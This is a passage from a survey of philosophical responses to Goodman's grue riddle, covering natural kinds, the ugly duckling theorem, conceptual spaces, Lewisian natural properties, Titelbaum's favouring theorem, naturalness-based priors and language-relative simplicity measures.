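Quine used the same idea to deal with the red pencil that seemed to confirm "all ravens are black". Non-ravens, such as pencils, oceans and prime numbers, have too little in common to form a kind. So the complement of a projectible predicate, the predicate true of everything else, need not be projectible. A red pencil is an instance of "whatever is not black is not a raven" but does not confirm it, and so does not confirm the equivalent hypothesis about ravens. Quine thus kept Hempel's equivalence condition and gave up the assumption that every instance confirms. According to *Natural kinds* (2016), a course handout on the essay, on this view a hypothesis is lawlike if it is logically equivalent to one that contains only projectible predicates.

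Quine's rule fits most people's reaction to the pencil, but it fits Hempel's flame test less well. If an unknown substance does not burn yellow and then proves to contain no sodium salt, it does seem to support "all sodium salts burn yellow". Under Quine's rule it gives no support, because neither "does not burn yellow" nor "is not a sodium salt" picks out a kind.

Quine argued that some standard of similarity must be inborn. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will afterwards respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. If it did not already treat some stimuli as more similar than others, the reward could not teach it anything, since every new stimulus would be equally similar to the circle. This argument requires only that some standard be inborn, whether or not colour has a primary place in it. The computer scientist John McCarthy, in his *Notes on Quine's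 Natural Kinds* (1987), doubted that colour does, because children are slow to learn colour words despite their parents' efforts, and find "apple" easier than "yellow".

Quine used natural selection to explain why an inborn standard of similarity suits the world well enough for predictions to succeed. Creatures that are always wrong in their inductions, he wrote, have "a pathetic but praiseworthy tendency to die before reproducing their kind". He knew that the theory of evolution itself rests on induction, but did not see this as a problem, because he thought that nobody can assess induction from outside science and that within science it is reasonable to ask how human beings came to predict better than chance.

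Goodman objected that selection could not have favoured green over grue, since both have been equally useful up to now. A biologist could reply that an animal whose sense of similarity will shift at *t* would need an internal clock set for *t*, and that nothing in its history would have produced one. This is a good explanation by ordinary standards, which Quine allowed himself to use, but it would not persuade someone who still needed a reason to project biological regularities in the usual way.

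Human beings also revise the standard of similarity they are born with. Colour is conspicuous and helps animals find food, but it matters little in physics. In a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine described how people move from the "animal sense of similarity" to one based on scientific theory, in which things are similar to the degree that they are "interchangeable parts of the cosmic machine revealed by science". Kahane's whale example is therefore easier for Quine to handle than it was for Goodman, because anatomy can show that whales belong with cows and not with cod, however long people have made predictions about "fish".

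Quine could not say in general terms what similarity is. One proposal, which he traced to Carnap, defined a kind as a set whose members are all more similar to one another than they all are to anything outside it. Quine's counterexample is the set of all red round things, red wooden things and round wooden things. Any two members share at least one of the three features, and perhaps nothing outside the set resembles every member even that much. The set would then count as a kind, although it includes a yellow croquet ball and a red rubber ball but leaves out a yellow rubber ball. He concluded that a mature science stops needing a general notion of similarity and replaces it with something specific, as chemists do when they compare the composition of molecules.

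### The ugly duckling theorem

Similarity cannot be defined by counting shared properties if every possible predicate counts equally. The physicist Satosi Watanabe published a proof of this in 1969, the year of Quine's essay. He called it the theorem of the ugly duckling because it implies that a duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

Three stones are enough to show how it works. Stone 1 is green and somebody examined it before *t*. Stone 2 is green and stone 3 is blue, and nobody examined either of them before *t*. If predicates that are true of the same stones count as one, there are eight possible predicates, one for each way of choosing some, all or none of the stones:

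| Predicate | Stone 1 | Stone 2 | Stone 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examined before *t* | yes | no | no |
| Green but not examined before *t* | no | yes | no |
| Blue | no | no | yes |
| Green | yes | yes | no |
| Grue | yes | no | yes |
| Not examined before *t* | no | yes | yes |
| Green or blue | yes | yes | yes |
| Both green and blue all over | no | no | no |

All three stones share "green or blue". Stones 1 and 2 also share "green", stones 1 and 3 share "grue", and stones 2 and 3 share "not examined before *t*". Each pair shares exactly two predicates, so counting shared predicates gives no reason to group the green stones together.

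The general proof follows the same pattern. Suppose that a language can distinguish $n$ sorts of thing. A predicate either applies or does not apply to each sort, which gives $2^n$ predicates. To find those that two things of different sorts share, fix the answer for both sorts as "applies". The answers for the remaining $n-2$ sorts are free, so the two things share $2^{n-2}$ predicates, whichever things they are. By the same reasoning, another $2^{n-2}$ are true of only the first thing and $2^{n-2}$ of only the second. If similarity is the proportion of shared predicates among all those that apply to either thing, it always equals

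$$\frac{2^{n-2}}{2^{n-2}+2^{n-2}+2^{n-2}} = \frac{1}{3}$$

In *Epistemological Relativity* (1986), Watanabe treated the ugly duckling and Goodman's grue emerald as two cases of the same relativity to language and proved a general theorem covering both.

The result holds even for the three stones, although philosophers often blame it on the fact that any two things share infinitely many properties. Blumson's *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* emphasizes that it holds in finite cases generally. Blumson also argues that it is harder than it looks to avoid the result by recognizing fewer properties. If one drops every predicate that is true of nothing, the answer is still one third. The philosopher David Armstrong was more selective, holding that if something has two properties, their conjunction is also a property, but that properties have no disjunctions or negations.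 If a ball is red and round, then "red and round" is also a property. But "red" is logically equivalent to "red, or both red and round", which is a disjunction of two properties, so Armstrong's rules exclude it unless "red" and "red and round" are the same property. The same goes for "round". Each thing therefore has at most one property, and any two things that differ have no properties in common.

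Blumson's own proposal is to keep all the properties and give them different weights. Recognizing fewer properties then amounts to giving some a weight of one and the rest a weight of zero. He assigns each predicate $a$ a degree of "peculiarity" $p(a)$ between 0 and 1, and its weight is $1-p(a)$. If peculiarity worked like probability, the peculiarity of "red or orange" would be the sum of the peculiarities of "red" and "orange". Then if red were as peculiar as yellow, and orange as peculiar as purple, "red or orange" would have to be exactly as peculiar as "yellow or purple", although red and orange things look alike and yellow and purple things do not. So Blumson requires only that

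$$p(a \text{ or } b) \geq p(a) + p(b)$$

when nothing can be both $a$ and $b$.

This ensures that a disjunction never has more weight than either of its parts, but it does not favour "green" over "grue". Each is true of two stones in the table and is a disjunction of the descriptions that single out those stones. Exchanging stones 2 and 3 throughout would turn any permissible set of weights that favours "green" into one that favours "grue". The weights therefore have to come from somewhere else. Lewis later took them from the naturalness of properties, and Goodman from what matters to people.

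### Goodman against similarity

Goodman made a count like Watanabe's in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972), where he called similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack". He argued that calling two things similar tells us almost nothing until we add in what respect. Appealing to the important respects does not solve the problem, he added, because importance changes with the situation. He imagined two glasses of colourless liquid and one of bright red liquid. The colourless two seem the most alike, but if one holds water, the other hydrochloric acid, and the red one water with a drop of vegetable dye, a thirsty person would group the two glasses of water together.

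Goodman denied that similarity explains induction. Whatever happens, the future will be like the past in some respect. If the emeralds first examined after *t* are blue, for example, they will be like the earlier green ones in being grue. The principle that the future will resemble the past therefore rules nothing out, and anyone who says which resemblances to rely on has already answered the riddle. He suggested that similarity may instead depend on induction, because people count things as similar when they share predicates that inductive practice has made projectible.

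This defeats any attempt to derive similarity from logic, but Quine was not attempting that. His standard of similarity is a fact about animals. The theorem shows only that such a standard must weight some features more than others, as the experiment with the red circle already suggested. The example of the glasses shows that the weights vary, but not that they vary without limit. Thirst makes people attend to what a liquid is made of, but no ordinary need makes them group green stones found before a certain date with blue stones found later. Still, Quine had described the standard only by its effects, and a theory of projection needs a fuller account of its structure.

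### Conceptual spaces

The Swedish philosopher Peter Gärdenfors agreed that nobody can define similarity by counting shared properties, and started from similarity instead. In work from 1990 onward, including his book *Conceptual Spaces* (2000), he represented qualities as points in a space whose dimensions are ways things can vary, such as weight, pitch or hue. The closer two points are, the more similar the qualities.

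Measuring similarity by distance works well in some cases where counting shared properties is difficult. In mass, a 2-kilogram object is more like a 3-kilogram object than a 10-kilogram one. To get this result from shared properties, Blumson needs to give some weight to a property such as "between 1 and 4 kilograms". But infinitely many narrower properties, such as "between 1 and 3.5 kilograms", must then have at least as much weight, so the total becomes infinite. In a conceptual space, the distances are 1 kilogram and 8 kilograms. Blumson acknowledges the difficulty but replies that theories based on distance also have problems with infinity.

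A property is a region of the space, and Gärdenfors proposed that natural properties are *convex* regions. A region is convex if everything between any two of its points also belongs to it. If two shades are green, any shade between them should also be green.

Hues form a circle, with red at 0°, yellow at 90°, green at 180° and blue at 270°. Suppose "green" covers the hues from 135° to 225° and "blue" those from 225° to 315°. Adding an axis for the date when somebody first examines a thing turns the circle into a cylinder. Green is a straight band along the cylinder. Grue follows the green band until *t*, then jumps to the blue band.

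An emerald with a hue of 180° examined a year before *t* is green, and a stone with a hue of 240° first examined three years after *t* is blue, so both are grue. The point halfway between them has a hue of 210° and a date one year after *t*. A stone there would be green, and therefore not grue. So grue is not convex, and a similar example shows that bleen is not convex either. Changing the units on either axis makes no difference, because a halfway point stays halfway.

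Convexity alone excludes jumps in hue but not slow drifts. Consider a band 30° wide whose centre, now at 180°, moves towards blue by a tenth of a degree a year. It is convex over any period in which it moves less than 150° round the circle, and it contains a century of emeralds with hues very close to 180°. Yet in 600 years the whole band would be blue. Gärdenfors also required a natural property to be a convex region of a single *domain*, a group of dimensions that belong together, as hue, brightness and saturation do. This stricter condition excludes both the drifting band and grue, because they combine colour with dates. A drawback is that people do make sound predictions about colours that change with time, such as that of a fading dye, and the theory has to treat these as something other than natural properties.

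### Can a grue speaker choose other dimensions?

A grue speaker can draw a different circle. Let "hue\*" be the same as hue for things examined before *t*. For everything else, let it be 450° minus the hue, subtracting another 360° if the result exceeds 360°. This exchanges green and blue, since a hue of 270° becomes a hue\* of 180° and vice versa. With hue\* on the circle, grue is the straight band and green is the one that jumps. The two stones in the example now lie at 180° and 210°, and the point halfway between them, 195°, is grue. Grue also belongs to a single domain, because a grue speaker can say where a thing lies on the new circle without mentioning dates.

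Exchanging green and blue in this way reflects the circle, which leaves all the distances on it unchanged. English speakers and grue speakers therefore give the same distance between any two stones examined before *t*, and between any two stones not examined before *t*. They disagree only when they compare a stone from one group with a stone from the other. Nobody can settle that disagreement before *t* by comparing examined stones, because they all belong to the first group.

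Gärdenfors answered that the basic dimensions come from perception, which evolution has shaped, and not from the choice of a language. Psychologists can reconstruct them by asking people which things look most alike and arranging the items so that the distances match the replies. This is Quine's answer with a geometry added, and it is reasonable as an answer about human beings. The geometry explains exactly what is odd about grue for a creature with human perception, but it does not show that a creature with hue\* would be making a mistake.

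Perception does not supply some dimensions, such as electric charge. Scientists have to introduce these, so the question arises again. In *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, Scorzato (2025) tries to limit the choice of dimensions by asking which quantities people can measure directly, as part of a theory of simplicity.

### What makes a good set of regions

The convexity requirement still allows many regions. For example, cutting the colour circle at any four places gives four convex colours, as long as each piece covers less than half the circle. A common way to narrow the choice is to start from *prototypes*, the most typical examples of each concept, and assign every other point to the nearest one. With ordinary straight-line distance, this method always divides a space into convex regions, and it explains how someone can learn a concept from a few good examples.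 But it does not determine where the prototypes should go.

Terry Regier, Paul Kay and Naveen Khetarpal tested one answer in 2007 using colour names from 110 languages. They gave a language's naming system a higher score when colours with the same name were more alike and colours with different names were less alike. They then shifted all the system's boundaries round the hue circle by the same amount and scored it again. Shifting the boundaries can change the score because human colour space is uneven. In most of the languages, the real system scored higher than the shifted ones. The boundaries therefore seem to follow the shape of the space, although languages differ in how many colours they name.

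In 2020 Igor Douven and Gärdenfors proposed that a natural concept is a region in a well-designed division of the whole space. A good division has few enough concepts to remember but enough to be informative. Its prototypes are representative of their regions and easy to tell apart, and people can learn it from a few examples. This explains why an arbitrary slice of the colour circle can be convex without being a useful concept. But except for ease of learning by humans, these criteria take the distances as given, so someone who measured distance by hue\* would find that "grue" and "bleen" meet them as well as "green" and "blue" do.

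## 1983 onward: natural properties as the basis of projection

English speakers and people who measure colour by hue\* disagree about which stones are alike. A theory of perception can explain the disagreement without showing that either side is wrong. David Lewis thought that some resemblances are real regardless of anyone's language or senses, so one side could be wrong. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he called the properties behind these resemblances *natural*.

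### A minority of special properties

For Lewis a property is any class of things, actual or merely possible, so being grue is a property just as being green is. Any two things then share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, so properties in general cannot explain resemblance. Lewis therefore singles out a small minority of properties as natural. Things that share a natural property resemble each other, and natural properties are the ones that matter to what things can cause. The perfectly natural ones, such as unit electric charge, are roughly those needed to describe the world completely. Other properties are natural to some lesser degree.

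Lewis left open what makes some properties natural and others not. Things that share a perfectly natural property may literally have something in common, a "universal" of the kind Armstrong believed in, or some classes may simply be natural, with no further explanation. Either way, people do not make a property natural by taking an interest in it.

On this view, Goodman's table of definitions is correct but does not put "green" and "grue" on a par. Carnap had also believed that some properties are simple in any language, but he expected to find them by analysing concepts. Lewis left the search to physics. For example, everyone already knew that neutrinos belong to different classes, because any two things do, but physicists discovered that a natural property distinguishes some neutrinos from others.

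Lewis doubted that colours are universals, so "green" is not perfectly natural. He needed only the claim that it is more natural than "grue".

### What speakers mean and what they may expect

Lewis used natural properties to answer Kripke's sceptic, who asked what makes it true that someone meant "plus" and not "quus". Lewis agreed that nothing in the person's history need settle the matter. But he held that what someone means also depends partly on how natural the candidate meanings are, and adding is more natural than "quadding", which is "worse by a disjunction". If the person's history fits both, they mean addition by default. Someone can still mean quus, but this takes something extra, such as announcing a plan to tease philosophers. Likewise, past speakers meant green by "green" unless they did something to show otherwise. This would remove Dorst's difficulty about which class became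 entrenched, though Goodman could not have accepted the remedy.

Weatherson (2013), in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, argues against the usual reading of Lewis, on which a word means the most natural property that roughly fits its use. In the 1983 paper, Lewis thought the interpretation of people's beliefs and desires came first. A perverse interpretation, on which someone expects disaster in every place they will never observe, can still account for everything they do. Lewis excluded such interpretations with a principle of charity, on which we attribute to people the attitudes that would be reasonable given the lives they have led. He added that this includes attributing to them a bias towards believing that things are green rather than grue.

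So the theory of meaning assumes that it is reasonable to expect emeralds to be green. Bradley (2020), in *Naturalness as a Constraint on Priors*, observes that Lewis never defended this assumption. Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, notes that Lewis never claimed to have solved Goodman's problem, although "green" and "grue" were among his favourite examples. Other philosophers went further and said that natural properties are the projectible ones.

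### Causal powers and mechanisms

In "Causality and Properties" (1980), the American philosopher Sydney Shoemaker gave a causal account of genuine properties. He held that a property's identity is determined by what it contributes to the causal powers of the things that have it. Being knife-shaped, for example, gives a thing the power to cut wood if it is also made of steel. He counted being grue among the "mere-Cambridge" properties, which a thing can gain or lose without really changing. After *t*, a grue emerald and a bleen one can have the same powers.

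A grue speaker can try to define powers in a grue-like way too. Shoemaker conceded that nobody can explain genuine properties, causal powers and similarity except in terms of one another. He could fairly reply that a distinction can be real even if it can't be defined in independent terms. More seriously, his account explains why things with the same properties behave alike, but not why the next emerald should have the same properties as the last.

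From the 1980s, Richard Boyd argued that many scientific kinds are clusters of properties that occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Common descent, inheritance and development keep lungs, milk and warm blood together in mammals, with some exceptions. So measurements of other mammals are evidence about whales, even if the word "mammal" is new. The chemistry of emeralds likewise connects their colour with their composition, but no known mechanism connects a stone's colour with the date someone first examines it.

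Boyd's account suits biology better than Lewis's does, since a species can be a good basis for prediction without being close to fundamental. But observations of a mechanism before *t* also fit the hypothesis that it will work differently after *t*. Boyd accepted that scientists use theories they already hold to judge what is projectible, and thought this was harmless if those theories are approximately true. That explains how good categories can lead to better ones, but not how someone who had no good categories to start with could tell good ones from bad.

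### Titelbaum's theorem

Titelbaum proved that this difficulty is general. He considered a relation of *evidential favouring*, in which evidence *e* favours one hypothesis, *h₁*, over another, *h₂*. The relation is objective, meaning that it does not vary with who has the evidence. It need not come in degrees or rank every pair of hypotheses. He examined three conditions:

1. *Antisymmetry.* The same evidence never favours *h₁* over *h₂* and also *h₂* over *h₁*.
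2. *Substantivity.* In at least some cases, evidence favours one hypothesis over another although the evidence and the two hypotheses are logically independent. If someone draws a number from one to ten at random and it is between one and five, this favours "it is odd" over "it is between four and seven".
3. *Identical treatment of predicate permutations.* Suppose that *e* favours *h₁* over *h₂*. If one exchanges predicates throughout all three sentences, the new evidence sentence favours the new first hypothesis over the new second one.

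The third condition applies only to languages that are *adequate*, meaning rich enough to express the structure of the evidence and hypotheses. The languages must also be *faithful*, meaning that each complete description in the basic predicates fits some possible situation, and each possible situation fits exactly one description. These requirements prevent anyone from getting the result by hiding relevant details or logical connections. The theorem is that no antisymmetric relation can meet both the second and third conditions if there is always another logically independent property to add to a language.

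A language for two stones illustrates the idea. Somebody has examined stone 1 but not stone 2, and each stone is green, blue, red or white. The language has two basic predicates, "J" and "K". "J" is true of stone 1 if it is green or blue, and of stone 2 if it is green or red. "K" is true of stone 1 if it is green or red, and of stone 2 if it is blue or red. Every combination of colours then has its own description:

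| Colour | Stone 1 | Stone 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Green | J and K | J but not K |
| Blue | J but not K | K but not J |
| Red | K but not J | J and K |
| White | neither | neither |

Suppose the evidence is that stone 1 is green, which in this language means that it is J and K. One hypothesis is that stone 2 is green (J but not K), and the other is that it is blue (K but not J). If we exchange "J" and "K" throughout, the evidence becomes "stone 1 is K and J", which has the same content, but the two hypotheses swap places. So if the evidence favours green over blue for stone 2, and the favouring relation treats all predicates identically, the evidence must also favour blue over green, which would violate antisymmetry. Observing a green stone therefore cannot favour predicting that another stone is green over predicting that it is blue, unless the favouring relation treats some predicates differently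 from others.

Titelbaum's proof gives a recipe for constructing such a language for any logically independent evidence and hypotheses. It pairs each complete description on which only *h₁* is true with one on which only *h₂* is true, matching them on whether *e* is true. If there are too few descriptions of one sort, the recipe splits some of them by adding an irrelevant detail, such as whether a stone's mass in grams has a 3 in the first decimal place. It then chooses new predicates so that an exchange of two of them turns each description into its partner and leaves the evidence as it was. (The recipe also works for most hypotheses that exclude each other, as in the example, provided that both could be false.)

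Goodman had criticized particular theories of confirmation, whereas this result covers every rule for favouring, including informal ones that nobody could write down. It implies that any rule that favours one prediction over the other already favours some properties over others before any evidence comes in, but not that "green" and "grue" are equally good. Background facts, such as Norton's fact that gems of one type usually share a colour, do not help unless they entail the prediction, because one can add them to the evidence and apply the recipe again.

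The languages in the proof contain only names, one-place predicates and words such as "not" and "or". They cannot express "all" or "some", or the observation that two colours are similar. Titelbaum considers this the best objection to the theorem, because richer evidence might support predictions that simple evidence cannot. He replies that anyone who defends this view must deny that creatures with only simple evidence could reasonably predict anything their evidence does not entail. Most believers in objective evidence would find that hard to accept, but the reply does not extend the proof to richer languages.

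### Can evidence show which properties are natural?

A believer in natural properties can accept the theorem and say that natural properties have a special status in the favouring relation. Titelbaum asks how anyone could find out which properties are natural, though he does not deny that some are.

His example is an investigator, Pedro, who wants to know which of two hypotheses his evidence favours and needs a list of natural properties to find out. If science has to discover which properties are natural, Pedro has to get the list from his evidence. But his evidence does not entail any particular list, so he has to determine which list it favours, and for that he already needs the list.

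Pedro might instead use a method that produces the list and the verdict together, by looking for the simplest theory, seeking the best explanation or relying on trained judgement. Any such method starts with evidence and two hypotheses and ends with a verdict, so the theorem applies to it. If its verdicts go beyond what the evidence entails, the method itself favours some properties in advance.

Even if words tend to refer to natural properties, as Lewis's theory of meaning holds, this may not justify Pedro in trusting the well-established words in his own language. When the chemist Antoine Lavoisier introduced "oxygen" in the eighteenth century, "phlogiston" was the older word, and it did not stand for anything natural. A chemist of the time could not have chosen between the theories by the age of their words.

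Another suggestion is that the circle is virtuous, as Goodman said of the circle between rules and inferences. Pedro could begin with a provisional list and some judgements about evidence, and adjust each to fit the other. Titelbaum argues that either people who start from different lists end with different results, so the outcome depends on the person, or everybody ends with the same result, in which case the method cannot be neutral. Suppose one person begins with "green" on the list, and another begins with "grue" wherever the first has "green". If both end by preferring "green", something in the method must have favoured it. The argument concerns adjustments made while the total evidence stays the same, and Titelbaum grants that people who keep gathering evidence may approach the truth even from a bad start.

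Titelbaum considers three ways out. One is *hard externalism*, on which natural properties determine which hypothesis the evidence favours, but people can never tell that the evidence favours it. Titelbaum objects that Copernicus's successors could tell that the evidence favoured their astronomy, even though they were seriously mistaken about the subject's basic categories. He also imagines a chemist, Roxy, whose evidence favours neither oxygen nor phlogiston. If "oxygen" is projectible, she is justified in predicting that one imagined experiment after another will turn out as the oxygen theory implies. She could then count these predictions as support for the theory without doing any experiments. Externalists already face a similar objection about perception, and can reply that good eyesight gives people knowledge even if they cannot independently check their eyes. Titelbaum admits that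 he has no conclusive argument against them.

Titelbaum prefers a second way out, *subjectivism*, the view that what evidence favours depends on something about the person, such as their language, their theory of natural properties or their prior probabilities. Once the prior is fixed, the rules of probability determine what the evidence supports, so people can still reason badly. But two people with the same evidence may reasonably disagree, and someone whose prior favours grue emeralds need not be making a mistake. A subjectivist can say that people nearly always agree about emeralds because biology and upbringing give them similar starting points, though this doesn't justify the agreement to an outsider.

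The remaining option is to know which properties are natural without relying on evidence. Titelbaum argues that the usual reasons for thinking "grue" is obviously unnatural are unreliable. "Bilaterally symmetrical" has a complicated definition in terms of left and right fins, yet it is a legitimate predicate. "At home" applied to three different places while he was in graduate school, but it was still safe to predict that he would be at home at the end of the day. Aristotle's followers thought that nonliving things naturally move in straight lines below the moon and in circles above it, and it took discoveries by Newton and others to show that location makes no such difference.

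### Naturalness and prior probabilities

Bradley nevertheless defends a version of this last answer. He separates the question of which properties exist in the actual world from the question of which would be natural in a world of a given kind. The first requires evidence, but he thinks the second does not. A reader of a Newtonian physics textbook can work out that mass is perfectly natural and momentum is not, without knowing whether the textbook describes the actual world. One can therefore use naturalness to set prior probabilities before any evidence comes in.

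He illustrates the effect with two emeralds, each green or blue. Equal probabilities for the four combinations would rule out learning from experience, as they did for Carnap. Suppose instead that, as on Carnap's preferred method, the two uniform combinations get 1/3 each and the two mixed ones 1/6 each. Finding one green emerald then raises the probability that the other is green from 1/2 to

$$\frac{1/3}{1/3+1/6} = \frac{2}{3}$$

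But if the emerald found first is grue if green, the other is grue if blue, and one gives 1/3 each to "both are grue" and "both are bleen", the same observation lowers the probability to 1/3. Bradley's rule is to describe each possibility in terms of perfectly natural properties and give higher priors to those with simpler descriptions. Rewording a hypothesis therefore does not change its prior. For example, "All emeralds are grue if observed before *t*, and otherwise bleen" has the same prior as "All emeralds are green" because the two mean the same thing.

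Bradley also considers Michael Huemer's alternative, which assigns equal probability to each of the most basic explanations. Suppose the possible laws give every emerald a chance of 1, 1/2 or 0 of being green, and each law has a prior probability of 1/3. Observing one green emerald then raises the probability that the next is green from 1/2 to 5/6. Bradley argues that this method also relies on naturalness, both to decide which explanations are basic and to exclude a law that all emeralds are grue.

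Carnap's later work favoured concepts tied to the human senses, but Bradley finds this too dependent on physiology. Growing receptors for infrared light should not change how probable various possible worlds were before any evidence. He also gives the example of jade, which is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. They look and feel alike, but philosophers who discuss the example do not treat this similarity as a reason to project "jade" from one mineral to the other.

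Bradley's theory has two weak points. First, it assumes for convenience that "green" and "blue" are perfectly natural, which they are not. In terms of fundamental physics, even "all emeralds are green" would need a very long description, and the date in "grue" would add comparatively little. How much this matters depends on how one measures the simplicity of a description. Avni (2024), in *Indistinguishability as a constraint on priors*, points out that Bradley's method needs such a measure, and that finding one is arguably an unsolved problem. Second, Bradley admits that his priors do not compare worlds with entirely different fundamental properties, such as a Newtonian world and a quantum one. Scientists often have to make choices of this sort, which resemble the one between phlogiston and oxygen. Bradley's answer to Titelbaum is therefore plausible for emeralds, where the candidate properties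 are already known, but it does not yet cover cases where scientists are still looking for them.

### Why should natural properties matter?

Even if people knew the complete list of natural properties, they could ask why they should use those properties to make predictions. Shamik Dasgupta called this the problem of missing value in *Realism and the Absence of Value* (2018). Sider (2022), in *Dasgupta's Detonation*, explains the argument in order to answer it. A property is "shmatural" if it stands to natural properties as "grue" and "bleen" stand to "green" and "blue". People who believe in natural properties think it is objectively better to theorize with them than with shmatural ones, and not just because of human interests. But naturalness is a purely metaphysical status, so they must explain why it has this value.

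They might answer that preferring natural properties is part of what "rational" means. Dasgupta responds that someone else could use the word for a different standard, on which people should prefer shmatural properties. Every explanation of why the first standard matters seems to have a counterpart for the second. He does not conclude that people ought to predict grue emeralds, but recommends returning to a view like Goodman's. The abstract of a 2016 talk in the UNC Philosophy Department's *Speaker Series* describes this as the view that people project categories reflecting their own interests and concerns onto a structureless world.

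Bradley takes the connection between naturalness and rational priors as basic. He argues that explanations of this kind have to stop somewhere, and cites Dasgupta's own remark that it is hard to say why knowledge requires truth, except that this is what knowledge is. That is a fair reply to a demand for endless explanations, but an unexplained principle is easier to accept for knowledge, where few people dispute it, than for a disputed preference among properties.

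Sider tries to show that a rival standard does not make the ordinary one arbitrary. Whether a sweet apple cocktail counts as a "martini" is not an objective matter, he says, because people could have used the word slightly more strictly for the same purpose, and that meaning would have been just as natural. But if there were exactly one atom of lithium on Mars, it would be an objective matter that Mars has lithium. Someone could invent a word that applies to all lithium except that atom, but its meaning would be much less natural. Sider argues that "ought" is like "lithium" in this respect. It could have a meaning that favours shmatural properties, but that meaning is far less natural than the usual one, so it does not threaten the objectivity of the claim that scientists ought to look for laws about natural properties.

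Dasgupta could reply that this test of objectivity already gives naturalness a special role, and that a defender of shmatural properties could devise a matching test. Sider accepts that such a test exists, but says he aims to show that believers in natural properties can reasonably keep their view, not to convert someone who rejects it. Goodman similarly had to defend "projectible" against "protoprojectible" by pointing out that "projectible" was better entrenched. Unlike Goodman, Sider can say that a community with a long history of projecting "grue" would be wrong and not merely different, but he can support this only by relying on the distinction the community rejects.

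## How simplicity came to be seen as relative to a language

Bradley's priors favour hypotheses with short descriptions, but only if the descriptions use natural properties. Many people who hear about "grue" would drop that condition. They say that "all emeralds are green" is the simpler hypothesis because its rival needs a date and a second colour. In English they are right. Without the word "grue", the rival is "all emeralds are green if examined before *t* and otherwise blue", which takes eleven words instead of four. But Goodman's exchange of definitions also reverses the lengths, so someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" can say "all emeralds are grue" in four words but needs eleven to express what English speakers mean by "all emeralds are green".

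### Any theory in three symbols

A new word can shorten a whole theory as easily as it shortens one hypothesis. Scorzato points out that one can write the assumptions of any theory as "Ξ = 0". Richard Feynman had played the same trick in his physics lectures of the early 1960s, where he called the single quantity the "unworldliness" of the world. The recipe is short:

1. Move everything in each equation to the left, so that $F = ma$ becomes $F - ma = 0$.
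2. Turn any assumption that is not an equation into one, using a quantity that is 0 if the assumption is true and 1 if it is false.
3. Square all the left-hand sides and add them up. The total is zero only if every assumption holds.
4. Call the total Ξ.

If Ξ measures how far the world departs from a theory, the whole theory can be written as Ξ = 0. Newton's mechanics then has one law with three symbols, and so does a far-fetched theory that fits the same data. For emeralds, Ξ could be the number that are not green, so Ξ = 0 means that all emeralds are green. Someone who prefers "grue" can write an equally short law by letting Ξ be the number that are not grue.

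Scorzato shows that other measures of simplicity fail in the same way. Some philosophers count the kinds of thing a theory says exist, but one can always introduce a single kind that includes all the others. Others count the assumptions that a theory's defenders added only to reconcile it with conflicting data, but if the theory has just one assumption, nobody can separate the added parts from the rest.

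The definition of Ξ is very long only in the old vocabulary. Someone who takes Ξ as a basic term can state the theory without the definition, and needs the old words only to translate for other people. Counting the definition against the theory's simplicity may seem fair, but it requires first deciding which words can go undefined, which was the original question.

### Curves and adjustable parameters

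Scientists often appeal to simplicity when they draw a curve through measurements. Hempel had noticed that many curves fit a finite set of measurements, and the usual advice is to choose the simplest. In *Gruesome Simplicity*, Priest (1976) applied Goodman's riddle to this use of simplicity. Suppose, for example, that a quantity *y* has been 0, 1 and 2 when *x* was 0, 1 and 2. The straight line $y = x$ and the cubic curve $y = x^3 - 3x^2 + 3x$ both fit perfectly, but at $x = 3$ the line gives 3 and the cubic gives 9. The line seems simpler because specifying a straight line takes two numbers (its slope and its height at zero), while specifying a cubic takes four.

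Now let *z* be another quantity, defined as $z = y - x(x-1)(x-2)$. The subtracted term is zero at all three measured points, so *z* has also been 0, 1 and 2. Rewriting both curves gives:

| | In terms of *y* | In terms of *z* | Value of *y* at *x* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First curve | $y = x$ | $z = -x^3 + 3x^2 - x$ | 3 |
| Second curve | $y = x^3 - 3x^2 + 3x$ | $z = x$ | 9 |

Anyone who plots *z* will see a straight line where others see a cubic, and will predict that *y* is 9. Since *y* equals $z + x(x-1)(x-2)$, each quantity can be defined in terms of the other, as with "green" and "grue". A ban on changing variables would be too strict, because scientists routinely change them, as when they plot logarithms so that exponential growth appears as a straight line.

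Bonk (2023) mentions in *Functionspaces, simplicity and curve fitting* that some philosophers allow simplicity only a practical role in science. In 1994 Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober tried to give it more than that. They used a theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike to argue that simpler families of curves are preferable because they can be expected to predict better. A family with many adjustable parameters can fit the random errors in a set of measurements, and will then predict new measurements badly. Akaike's criterion corrects for this by subtracting the number of parameters from the logarithm of the likelihood of the family's best-fitting curve.

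Scott DeVito objected in *A Gruesome Problem for the Curve-Fitting Solution* (1997) that if Forster and Sober were right, they would also have solved the new riddle, but that their solution is open to the problem it was meant to solve. He argued that the number of adjustable parameters may change with how the hypotheses are described. Defenders of the criterion reply that "number of parameters" is a loose name for a quantity in Akaike's theorem that stays the same under any redescription.

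The reply is correct about a given family. The straight lines in *y* form a family with two parameters, and rewriting them in terms of *z* leaves two. But the straight lines in *z* also form a family with two parameters. Since *y* and *z* are equal at the three measured points, both families fit the data equally well and get the same score under Akaike's criterion. The straight lines in *y* score better only if they are compared with the family of all cubics, which has four parameters. The criterion does not determine which families to compare, so somebody has to choose them. Forster and Sober had worried about a version of this problem. A family that contains a single curve has no adjustable parameters, so someone could cheat by waiting for the data, picking the curve that fits best and entering it as a family of its own. They argued that their wider framework forbids this, but the straight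 lines in *z* involve no such cheating, since someone could have proposed them before taking any measurements.

### Description length

Programming languages seem to offer a firmer basis for measuring simplicity. No computer can run "Ξ = 0" unless the program or the language itself defines Ξ, so one can no longer omit the definition just by declaring Ξ basic. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed measuring the complexity of a data sequence by the length of the shortest program that prints it. This length is the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, written $K_U(x)$ for a sequence *x* and a programming language *U*. The language must be *universal*, meaning that one can write a program in it for anything that any computer can calculate.

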